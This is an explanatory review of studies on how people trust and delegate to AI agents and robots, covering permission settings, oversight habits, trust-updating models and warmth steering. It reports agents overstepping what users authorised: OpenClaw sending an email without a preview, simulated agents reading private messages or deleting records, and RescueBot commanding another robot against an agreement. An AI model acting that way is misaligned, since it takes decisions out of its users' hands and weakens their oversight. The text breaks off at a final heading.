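The students trusted the agent least with the email, significantly less than with every other task except the schedule. Their demand for approval was by far the strongest for the email, and significantly higher than for every other task. The need for supervision and the wish to check results did not differ reliably between tasks. So the students wanted the agent to stop for approval before sending the email, but didn't particularly want to watch it more closely while it worked.

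Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning regret that the agent did more than the user would have authorised, rather than regret over an error. None of the seven ratings measured regret. The idea came from the written answers, which two researchers sorted by theme. They noticed that students often judged the output a success but expressed discomfort that the agent had acted without permission. All 20 answers about the email mentioned that the agent sent it without asking, and 18 mentioned wanting a preview. Eight students were also surprised that OpenClaw had saved the schedule as a file, and one complained that it had "failed to mention" this.

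This is reasonable evidence that the reaction exists, but weaker evidence of how strong it is. Students asked for the riskiest part of a task would name something even if they were fairly content, so their unanimity mainly shows that they agreed on where the risk lay. The email also had the lowest success rating, so students may have lost some trust because the email was less satisfactory. However, this does not explain well why they wanted the agent to ask for approval, because the schedule had the next lowest rating and they had little desire for the agent to ask before making it.

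A more serious difficulty is that the task was to draft and send the email. One student acknowledged having told OpenClaw to send it once written, but still thought that a person should have reviewed it first, in case they wanted to add or remove something. The student had authorised sending an email, but not this particular one, which did not exist when they gave the instruction. Delegation regret therefore seems to cover both cases where an agent does something nobody requested and cases where it does what the user requested without giving them a last chance to change it. An agent could avoid the first kind by following instructions closely, but not the second.

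### What made the email different

Pochampally and colleagues think the email stood out because it was irreversible and visible to someone else, rather than because the stakes were high. They had classed the email as moderate stakes and the submission check as high stakes, since a student who submitted the wrong file could lose marks. Yet students trusted the agent with the submission check about as much as with finding a deadline, and it was the task where they least wanted the agent to ask first.

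The comparison is good evidence that high stakes alone do not produce the reaction. Irreversibility alone cannot explain the difference either, because the researchers also classed the submission check as irreversible. Visibility to another person fits better, and so does the simpler explanation that OpenClaw sent the email itself but only identified the right file for the student to submit. The study can't separate these explanations because the email and the submission check differ in several ways at once, and no other task has the same combination of features as either. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge this and propose varying reversibility and visibility independently while keeping the stakes constant.

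A larger experiment suggests that both explanations are incomplete. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, errands and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. In this group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. About a third allowed each of the other five: buying travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions and reading private messages.

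Nearly everyone approved the call, even though it reaches another person and cannot be taken back, while most people refused to have their private messages read, which changes nothing and may be invisible to anyone else. The unpopular actions seem to make the user lose money, privacy or records for a benefit they may not want. With the call, the user loses almost nothing and could be saved a wasted journey. If this explanation is right, the students may have objected to the email because it said things in their name to a professor whose opinion mattered to them.

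The experiment also separates two ways of drawing the authorisation boundary. The airport call is outside the boundary for everyone if the instruction sets it, but inside for 30 of the 34 people if it depends on what the user would have approved. Delegation regret depends on approval, so an agent can do something unrequested without causing regret. But people differ in what they would approve, and the agent can't tell from the instruction what a particular user would approve.

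A person's approval may also depend on how the system asks for it. Another 35 people first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came up for a decision, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the rules group never had to decide on actions that a "never" rule had already blocked. But even counting those, the rules group stopped about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. They rated their control no lower than the other group did, so feeling in control was evidently a poor guide to how many unrequested actions went ahead.

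### Surprise, and who starts the delegation

Aviation researchers described a related problem long before language-model agents. Pochampally and colleagues cite work by Sarter and Woods on automation surprise, in which cockpit automation took correct but unexpected actions and its operators didn't understand what it had done or why. A clearer account of the system's behaviour would help those pilots. The students already understood that OpenClaw had sent an email, and they could have read such an account only after the email had gone.

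The two reactions can overlap. The students who found an unexpected schedule file were surprised first and could object only once they knew about it. If OpenClaw had mentioned the file, some of them might not have minded, since it was useful and easy to delete.

Who starts the delegation also matters. Pochampally and colleagues summarise work by Adam and colleagues in which people felt more in control and more satisfied when they handed over a task themselves. A handover started by the system could provoke reactance, a tendency to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom. This helps explain why people might resent an assistant that volunteers, but it explains the email less well, because the students had started that task themselves and still felt they had lost control of its last step.

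### When acting alone raises trust

An agent that departs from its instructions can also gain trust. *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust* (Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments in which people told a robot avatar which box to collect. Each box was worth points, and some robots could disobey. Participants then played a trust game, a standard behavioral measure of trust. They generally trusted robots that disobeyed to get them a better outcome more than robots that disobeyed without changing the outcome. The exception was a robot that prevented losses unreliably.

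Trust was unrelated to how much control people felt they had. *Robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, a summary of the project, describes a version with four robots, ranging from one that always did what the player wanted to one that acted entirely on its own. Players felt less in control as the robots became more independent, but their trust depended on whether the robots used that independence to help. Opinions of helpful disobedience were split, however. Woźniak and colleagues found two clusters of ratings for how cooperative the helpful robots were and how far people felt they were acting together with them, so an average would hide the people who disliked being overruled for their own good.

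Everyone in this game wants more points, so the player would approve of a robot disobeying to get them. What a user wants from an email is rarely so clear. The agent may write a message that is better by general standards than the user's own would have been, and still leave out the one thing the user wanted to say. Users are probably most likely to see autonomy as competence when the goal is simple and both the user and the agent know it.

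When the goal is less clear, people may pay more attention to motive. *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2022) reports an experiment in which 340 people judged an autonomous security robot. The experiment varied both how much authority the robot had to decide and whether its stated intent was benevolent or self-protective. People trusted the benevolent robot more, and its intent seemed to matter most when it had discretion over how to act. This makes sense, because a robot that needs permission for everything has little opportunity to act on a bad motive. The email agent's apparent motive should likewise matter more to a user who can't stop it.

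Fallahi and colleagues report that the trust Trafton and colleagues measured rose at each step as latitude to decide went from none to shared to full. Merely describing a robot as autonomous has a smaller effect. In the Pepper experiment, from *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues described the robot as either autonomous or remotely controlled, but a person controlled it in both cases. People rated the "autonomous" robot as more sincere (6.36 compared with 5.16 on an eight-point scale), perhaps because its words seemed to be its own rather than those of someone in another room. They did not rate it as significantly more capable, reliable or ethical. They also behaved much the same in both cases, as 13 of 16 showed the robot their identification when it was "autonomous" and 12 of 17 did when it was not. In a group this small,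 one significant difference among four ratings could easily be chance.

People also do not necessarily see autonomy itself as improper. In *Robocalypse?*, people who imagined a more autonomous robot rated its behaviour as slightly more socially acceptable (4.99) than did people who imagined a less autonomous one (4.54). None of these robots had agreed to leave a decision to the human and then made it anyway.

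### A robot that stops asking

For *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kroon (2025) had thirty people each lead a simulated search-and-rescue mission with two robots. RescueBot explored on its own, while HelperBot followed orders, and the team had agreed that the human would decide what HelperBot did. At first, RescueBot asked before using HelperBot. After about four minutes, it began ordering HelperBot to help with obstacles and victims without waiting for approval. Kroon made sure that these orders served the mission, so that the breach concerned RescueBot's integrity rather than its ability.

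Participants rated their trust after two minutes, just after the breach and at the end. The average score fell from 65 to 61 and then to 57, with typical differences between people of 11 to 16 points. The change over the three measurements was statistically significant, but that test doesn't show whether the four-point drop around the breach was significant on its own. The study also had no comparison group whose RescueBot kept asking, so trust might have fallen just as far with an obedient robot. The simulation slowed badly as the mission went on, and participants complained about slow robots and a chat window that was hard to follow, which may also have lowered trust.

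After the breach, RescueBot promised to do better. For half the participants, it also became less autonomous, and they got a button that could stop it from using HelperBot. Trust fell by a further 5.9 points in this group and by 1.4 points in the group that received only the promise, but the difference was not significant. Kroon suggests that the button may have kept the breach in people's minds, and it also gave them one more thing to manage.

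The written comments are more informative about the breach itself. Some people felt betrayed, while others were glad that RescueBot had relieved them of some of the burden of leading. One person said that they didn't need full control as long as the robots kept reporting what they were doing, but would have liked to keep HelperBot when RescueBot called it away. Another wrote that the robots had acted entirely on the person's decisions. This person apparently never noticed the breach or didn't count it as one, and overstepping can't reduce a user's trust if the user doesn't see it, even if it should.

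### One level of trust or several

Sending an email unchecked did not make the students trust OpenClaw less in everything that followed. Average trust fell to 3.10 for the email, which was the second task, but was back to 3.95 for the third. This suggests that users do not have a single level of trust in an agent. The fixed task order is a weakness of the study in other respects, but it helps here because every student rated three more tasks after the email.

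Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people calibrate their trust for each task rather than each agent, but the study didn't compare the ratings with how reliable OpenClaw was at each task. Students seem to have had one general level of trust, with an exception for sending things. The other four trust ratings lie between 3.80 and 3.95, although the tasks ranged from looking up a date to checking an assignment for submission. Students also gave a rating after every task, which may have encouraged them to treat the tasks separately.

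There is some evidence that people have a general level of trust in an agent that carries over between tasks. Biswas and colleagues, cited by Pochampally and colleagues, found that people's expectations of a multi-purpose AI system depend on the order of their experiences with it, and that people revise these expectations only cautiously from one task to the next. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people may judge an agent's competence in this general way, but decide separately for each kind of action how much freedom it should have. This fits the students' ratings, in which approval varied much more than trust. It also fits *When Should Users Check?* (2025), in which users' preferences about when to confirm an agent's work reflected how important and difficult they thought the task was.

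Both patterns appear among the people who set rules in Yan's experiment. When setting the rules, they hardly distinguished between kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four categories. Private information was a partial exception, since ten people chose "never" for it. But when faced with particular actions, they made distinctions that were not in their rules. Of the 31 people who had told the agent to ask before sending or publishing anything, all let it call the airport, but only 15 let it post about the trip.

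## How trust changes with shared history

Most of the experiments so far covered people's first hour with an agent. Someone who uses an agent for months sees it succeed and fail hundreds of times, so it matters how much a single result changes their trust, and whether that effect grows or shrinks over a long history.

### A simple updating rule

A simple model treats trust as a number from 0 to 1 and moves it part of the way towards each new result:

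new trust = old trust + rate × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Failures seem to move trust further than successes do, so this example assumes a rate of 0.1 after a success and 0.3 after a failure. A new user's trust in the email agent starts at 0.50. The first good reply raises it by 0.1 × (1 − 0.50), to 0.55. Each further success adds a little less because trust is already closer to 1, and after five successes in a row it reaches about 0.70. If the agent then quotes a supplier the wrong price, trust falls by 0.3 × 0.70, to about 0.49, which cancels the gain from all five successes.

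These numbers are an illustration and don't come from an experiment, but researchers can test the rule's predictions. It predicts that a failure lowers trust more when the user trusted the agent more beforehand. The same mistake at a trust level of 0.50 would have lowered it by only 0.15. The rule also gives the five-hundredth result as much weight as the fifth.

The unequal rates also matter in the long run. Suppose the agent succeeds in a share *p* of its tasks. Gains and losses balance, on average, when 0.1*p*(1 − *T*) = 0.3(1 − *p*)*T*, so trust *T* is *p*/(3 − 2*p*). Average trust eventually reaches about 0.57 for an agent that is right 80% of the time and 0.75 for one that is right 90% of the time. If trust here means the user's expectation of success, the user undertrusts both agents. With equal rates, trust would fluctuate around *p*.

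In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured how people's trust in an automated aid changed after each result. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, then tried to pick out the picture they had seen from each of 40 pairs. For each pair, they chose on their own, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

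So failures moved trust about three times as far as successes when the participant's own choices were the same. This is weaker evidence of a higher *rate* for failures than it seems, because trust had more room to fall than to rise. Someone whose trust is at 70 has 30 points to gain and 70 to lose, so even at the same rate, a failure would move their trust 2.3 times as far as a success. Average trust at the end was 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups, high enough that this could explain much of the imbalance. Those averages are also below the aid's accuracy of 70%, 80% and 90%, as a higher rate for failures would predict. If trust had settled by then, and if a point on the scale equals a percentage point of expected accuracy, the rate for failures would be about 1.4 to 2 times the rate for successes. Neither assumption is safe, but a rate three times as high is probably too high for this task.

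Trust also depended on how things turned out for the participant. Some participants chose correctly at first and then received a wrong recommendation. Their trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they ended up with the right one, although the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points among people who had been wrong and took it, but by only 1.2 among people who already had the answer. A user who catches the wrong price in a preview will therefore probably forgive the agent more easily than one who hears about it from the supplier, even though both have learned the same thing about the agent's ability.

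### From one task to the next

People take the rule's starting point from whatever they last did with the agent. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI assistant for three tasks in varying order, with ten items in each. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. For each item, people either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

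Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with the results of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on evidence. The Bayesian version has the same form as the simple rule, but its rate shrinks with experience. The rate equals 1/(*n* + *t*), where *t* counts the results seen in the task so far and *n* measures how firm the person's first opinion was. Someone with an *n* of 9 should use a rate of 0.1 for the first result and about 0.05 for the tenth. To estimate *n*, the researchers asked people beforehand what they would believe if the next answer was right and what they would believe if it was wrong.

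People adjusted in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula's benchmark. That benchmark came from their own answers to hypothetical questions, so they adjusted less than those answers implied they would. The main analysis fits one rate to successes and failures together, so it can't show whether failures counted for more. Slow adjustment is a particular problem when the agent changes, because a user who adjusts at half speed will overtrust it for longer if a silent update makes it worse.

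Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People who rated the assistant 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. A simpler analysis, which makes less allowance for people who are optimistic about every task, gives a figure of about 4. Biswas and colleagues regard any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, but this seems too strict. The same system did all three tasks, so a person who doesn't know how its skills are related could sensibly treat its performance on grammar as some evidence of how well it plans travel. In this experiment the inference happened to be misleading, because someone who had just watched the assistant answer picture questions would expect too much of its grammar.

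Believing the assistant was more accurate led people to hand over more items. Among people who thought it equally accurate, those with more confidence in themselves handed over fewer. So a month of good drafts may lead a user to let the email agent handle something it has never done before.

### Relationship equity

In 2020, de Visser and colleagues proposed that a person and a robot teammate build up "relationship equity", a running balance of goodwill that rises with each good exchange and falls with each bad one. These exchanges include the work itself and social acts such as jokes, apologies and admissions of weakness. The idea comes from research on couples, in which psychologists plotted the running total of positive minus negative expressions during a conversation. Couples whose total kept rising tended to do better later, and the ratio of positive to negative expressions has also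 predicted satisfaction and performance in work teams.

According to the theory, the balance affects how each partner sees what happens next. A large positive balance makes a failure matter less, while a negative one makes even a small failure serious. In the updating rule, goodwill would lower the rate for failures. If it lowered the rate from 0.3 to 0.1, the wrong price would reduce the user's trust from 0.70 to 0.63 instead of 0.49. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from De Visser and colleagues. With a fixed rate, the most trusted agent loses the most trust after a mistake, whereas relationship equity implies that it may lose the least.

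Whether accumulated goodwill helps users calibrate their trust after a mistake depends on where it came from. If the agent has given 200 correct replies, one wrong price is weak evidence against it, and the Bayesian formula also lowers trust only slightly. But if the goodwill comes from jokes and a pleasant manner, reacting just as calmly is overtrust. The theory counts both kinds of goodwill together, even though users can grow fonder of an agent over weeks of use without a matching record of good work.

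The theory also predicts that shared history changes how people give permission. Under the theory, partners with little goodwill rely on explicit agreements, such as one requiring the robot to ask before starting the next step. As goodwill grows, they drop these agreements and rely on an unspoken understanding. This saves effort but leaves more of the limits on what the robot may do unstated.

De Visser and colleagues call it a trust violation when a machine's behaviour departs from what its partner expects, usually because the machine has failed. The right response depends on whether the machine predicted the failure. If it did, it should lower the user's trust in advance, for example by warning that its price list may be outdated. The warning prepares the user for a failure but lowers trust unnecessarily if the machine succeeds, and frequent needless warnings could gradually erode trust.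 A machine that fails without warning, which De Visser and colleagues think may be the most common case, should try to repair trust by apologising, explaining the cause or promising to do better.

They also recommend lowering trust after a lucky guess, or after a mistake that the user has not noticed. The unnoticed mistake matters most for calibration, because an agent that apologised for the failures its users discovered but didn't mention the others would gradually lead them to trust it too much.

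De Visser and colleagues offer ten propositions for others to test but report no experiment. They describe the model as not yet ready to implement in software and deliberately leave open how to measure trust. Testing whether goodwill reduces the trust lost after a failure would require an experiment that built up different amounts of goodwill towards the same agent, then had the agent fail in the same way for every participant.

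Some indirect evidence suggests that good results make people see an agent as better intentioned. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed experiments in which a simulated robot scouted buildings and advised people whether to put on protective gear. The robot's sensor readings were scripted, so differences in how well people did came from their own choices to follow or ignore its advice. Among people who followed the advice equally often, those who chose correctly more often rated the robot as more benevolent and as having more integrity. In the first experiment, which had 24 buildings and 199 people in this analysis, being right 10 percentage points more often went with a benevolence rating about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale.

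Gurney and colleagues conclude that people credit the robot for outcomes they produced themselves. The data are correlational, so people who already liked the robot may have paid more attention to its explanations and so chosen better. If the conclusion is right, a user's view of an agent's motives depends partly on how well things have gone for the user.

### One failure in four kinds of team

In *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues varied how much the human and the machine needed each other. Eighty participants, mostly aged 18 to 24, searched for disaster victims in a simulation with an agent called RescueBot. In independent teams, either partner could clear obstacles and rescue victims alone. In teams with separate jobs, RescueBot cleared the obstacles and the human rescued the victims. In a third kind of team, the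 partners could act alone or jointly, and joint action was four times as fast. In the fourth, they had to do everything jointly.

RescueBot also gave every team the same three pieces of weather advice. The first, a warning of extreme rain, was correct. Then it predicted light rain and advised people to carry on, but the rain was heavy, and anyone caught outside lost 10 points in a game with a maximum score of 36. RescueBot explained the error and apologised. Its third piece of advice was correct. The table shows average trust on a five-point scale after each piece of advice. The number of people who followed the wrong advice is calculated from the reliance rates that Verhagen and colleagues report.

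| Team (20 people each) | Trust after first correct advice | After wrong advice | After second correct advice | Followed the wrong advice | Correlation of trust with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 12 | 0.42 |
| Separate jobs | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 15 | 0.40 |
| Joint action optional | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 15 | 0.60 |
| Joint action required | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 18 | 0.69 |

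Trust in RescueBot fell by more than a point in the teams with joint action and by about 0.6 in the others. It then rose again in all four kinds of team, but only the teams with joint action finished significantly below where they had started. The teams that had to act jointly still finished with the highest average trust, which had started higher and changed more. The four kinds of team did not differ significantly at any single point.

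Verhagen and colleagues suggest that relying on a partner for joint action feels riskier, so the partner's failures matter more. The higher starting point explains little, since under the updating rule it would make the fall only slightly larger. Trust may also have fallen further because more people in these teams suffered from the bad advice. Of the 20 people who had to act jointly, 18 followed it, compared with 12 in the independent teams, and Yang and colleagues found that a failure reduces trust more when it leads to a bad outcome. That difference is not statistically significant, and it can't fully explain the result. The wrong advice was followed by 15 people in each of two other groups, the teams with separate jobs and those with optional joint action, yet trust fell almost twice as far in the teams with optional joint action.

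These results don't fit relationship equity especially well. If working side by side builds goodwill, trust should have been best protected against a failure in the teams with joint action. But they had known RescueBot for only about four minutes, and nobody measured goodwill, so this is a weak test.

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that joint action makes calibration more accurate, because trust followed RescueBot's accuracy more closely in teams that acted jointly. They define accuracy as the share of advice that had been correct so far, which was 100% after the first piece of advice, 50% after the second and 67% after the third. By this standard, users should still be somewhat wary after the third piece, and those whose trust fully recovers have made an error. That is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else about RescueBot, but three pieces of advice are very little to judge by.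 The correlation between trust and accuracy also ignores the level of trust, so someone who trusted RescueBot far too much throughout could still score well. The kind of team had no detectable effect on whether people followed the advice.

Every team received the same apology, so the experiment can't show how much of the recovery came from the apology and how much from the correct advice that followed. Verhagen and colleagues describe earlier research on trust repair as mixed, but say apologies helped most consistently, especially when they included an explanation. The type of failure may also matter. RescueBot's mistake concerned its ability, and trust in it partly recovered within minutes. In Kroon's simulation, the robot broke an agreement about who was in charge, and trust kept falling after it promised to do better.

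### What experienced users do

Laboratory studies rarely last long enough to show how months of use affect people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage records from the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. When the paper came out in February 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could let it approve all its actions automatically. They could also interrupt it while it worked.

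| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it. Experienced users gave the agent more freedom and also stopped it more often.

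Anthropic thinks these users now focus their oversight where it is more useful. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and interrupt it when something goes wrong. The extra freedom may also be justified. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

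The increase in interruptions supports this view less strongly than it first appears to. Refusing a request also stops the agent but doesn't count as an interruption, so the 5% understates how often new users step in. Auto-approval may also lead to longer turns, which give users more time to interrupt. And because both figures are averages across users, they don't show that the people who switch off approval are the same people who interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical about the same data, observing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

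A count of interruptions also doesn't show whether users stop the right turns. In the earlier example, users B and C accepted the same number of answers, but only B could tell good ones from bad. The most common reason Anthropic identified for interruptions was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

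### Better oversight or growing complacency

The less favourable reading is that experienced users have grown complacent and stopped looking. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found some support for this. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference well within chance. How carefully someone reads an agent's code is therefore a poor guide to how carefully they read its requests, and a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

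Wu and colleagues found that people who gave agents more autonomy also approved requests without close review more often in 48 of 77 comparisons. Autonomy had no reliable link with the use of safeguards in any of 110 comparisons. These results suggest that people who grant more autonomy are not simply moving their oversight to the remaining requests or to safeguards. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without a close look, compared with 43% of the others. This gap remained after the researchers allowed for how long and how often people had used agents.

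Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, perhaps because a plan gives them more to judge. The 97% alone doesn't prove complacency, because if nearly all requests are harmless, a careful user will approve nearly all of them. A better measure of complacency is how often users approve requests they should refuse.

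In an experiment that Anthropic reported, 1,053 paid testers saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop suggests that testers paid less attention as the requests repeated. But they were not working on their own projects, and people probably take more care with files they need. Anthropic was also arguing for a new default with fewer requests, which gave it a reason to emphasise how poorly people review them.

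Both readings can be true if people oversee some things differently from others. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only about a third mentioned a risky command or a file the agent should not touch. Experienced users may well have become better at noticing when the work is going in the wrong direction but stopped reading the requests that would reveal an agent exceeding its permission. Both Anthropic studies and this survey concern software, where a developer can test the result. Someone whose agent sends emails gets less warning that the work has gone wrong.

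### Who stays, and what the settings mean

The February data compare users with different amounts of experience, so experience may not explain the differences. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the report appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These unusually heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let an agent work on its own, and people who distrusted it may have stopped using it.

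The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that this kind of selection could matter a great deal. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work accounted for only 2.1%. To separate learning from selection, researchers would need to follow the same people from their first session, including those who later stop using the agent.

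Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input and so produce more interruptions. It adds that its default setting pushed new users towards approving each action. Some of the rise in auto-approval may therefore come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in a mode that does not ask the user to approve each action, unless the user has chosen a different setting. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps. Before the change, users had to switch approvals off deliberately, which was some evidence of trust. A user who now runs the agent without approvals may trust it, or may never have opened the settings. Researchers who want to infer trust from these settings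 will learn more from users who turn approvals back on.

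## What warmth and attachment do to trust

Someone who has used an agent for months knows its track record better than a newcomer does, and may also have grown fond of it. If that user stops checking its work, usage logs can't show whether knowledge or fondness is the reason. Researchers can test whether closeness itself increases trust by changing how friendly a model is while keeping the rest of it as similar as possible.

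### A month with a friendlier model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and life experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. The least relationship-seeking version was formal and distant.

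They controlled this with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in stages, called layers, before it produces each word. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from these to strengthen or weaken a trait of the reply, such as friendliness. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding, until adding the vector made the first kind more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. They then made five versions of the model by adding the whole vector at one layer (the friendliest), adding half of it, leaving it out, subtracting half, and subtracting the whole (the most distant).

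Written instructions to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can persuade a model to drop them. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, the steered model's style moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models that had only written instructions.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional matters or UK policy, with a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones in the main trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

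| Rating | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Seems more like a friend than a tool | +14.48 |
| Perceived understanding | +10.34 |
| Engaging | +7.40 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Likeable | +5.44 |
| Reliance | +2.71 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |

Relationship-seeking versions lost much of their early appeal. They were 11 points more engaging than the formal versions in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, a drop of 62% based on unrounded figures, as people tired a little of them and warmed to the formal ones. Separation distress, meaning sadness that the week's conversations were over, rose during the month, and faster with the friendlier versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were also losing a paid routine that nearly all of them enjoyed. The end of the study may explain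 part of the rise, but not the 6-point gap between versions, because the study ended for everyone.

The results for helpfulness and reliance are the most relevant to trust. People found the friendlier versions no more helpful but reported relying on them slightly more, as we would expect if closeness led people to rely on an AI more than its performance justified. But this evidence is weak. The difference in reliance is small and only just statistically significant. The reliance score also averages two statements, one about having used the AI's information or advice that week and one about wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions. The second seems closer to missing someone than to trusting them. More importantly, Kirk and colleagues did not check whether the advice people acted on was accurate, so the extra reliance could have been justified.

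The subject of conversation affected reliance more than the model's manner did. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, although they rated the model 4.3 points less helpful. Their reliance could still reflect usefulness despite the lower ratings, because someone who talks about a difficult boss may get advice they can use the same week, which is rarely true of a debate about government policy.

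The biggest shift was in the role people gave the AI. On average they still saw it as more of a tool than a friend, but much less firmly when it behaved warmly. This view formed within a week and did not change after that. In the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, calling an AI a teammate barely changed how people saw it, so an AI's behavior seems to affect this view more than a label alone.

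Engagement, attachment and the sense of friendship all peaked when the friendliness vector was at half strength. They were lower at full strength, where the model's claims to have lived a life may have put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same scale. The median 2025 model scored 0.28 of full strength, in the range where attachment was still increasing, so making an ordinary chatbot somewhat warmer would probably deepen attachment to it.

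People clearly noticed the model's memory, but it had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version were more inclined to believe it remembered them, by 13 points. A friendly manner apparently gives some impression of a shared history even without memory.

### Competence, warmth and two kinds of empathy

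Kirk and colleagues changed many friendly behaviours at once. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) separated some of them in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. Their 115 participants, with an average age of 21, had more than 2,000 short exchanges in total with a chatbot about biology, history, healthy living or relationships. The researchers used the chatbot's instructions to vary its warmth and competence for about half the participants, and its cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling) for the rest. Each quality had a minimal, medium and maximal level, and every participant experienced all nine combinations of the two qualities varied for their group.

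The table shows how much ratings on a seven-point scale rose between the minimal and maximal levels.

| | Trust | Usefulness | Human-likeness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.31 | 3.02 | no reliable effect | 0.41 |
| Warmth | 0.60 | 0.53 | 1.31 | 0.76 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Affective empathy | no reliable effect | no reliable effect | 0.49 | 0.27 |

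Competence affected trust nearly four times as much as warmth did, which is reassuring because trust is better calibrated when it depends on competence. The result for affective empathy also fits Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people who attributed feelings to ChatGPT did not take more of its advice.

However, the ratio depends heavily on how bad the worst chatbot was. It was instructed to be barely competent, and few people would keep using such a product. Most of the gain from competence came from rising above that level. Going from medium to maximal competence added only 0.34 points of trust, while going from minimal to medium warmth added 0.54. Kadambi and colleagues did not test these two steps against each other, but if a chatbot already works reasonably well, making it less cold may increase trust as much as making it more competent.

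Warmth also raised ratings of the chatbot's *competence* by about 0.4 points, even though the instructions about competence stayed the same. Unless the warmer replies were better, some of the added trust came from people mistaking friendliness for ability. The effect of cognitive empathy is harder to interpret, because instructions to show more of it raised perceived competence by 0.8 points but perceived cognitive empathy by only 0.3. People may have trusted these versions because they seemed capable, whether or not they seemed understanding.

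### Humanlike design in six countries

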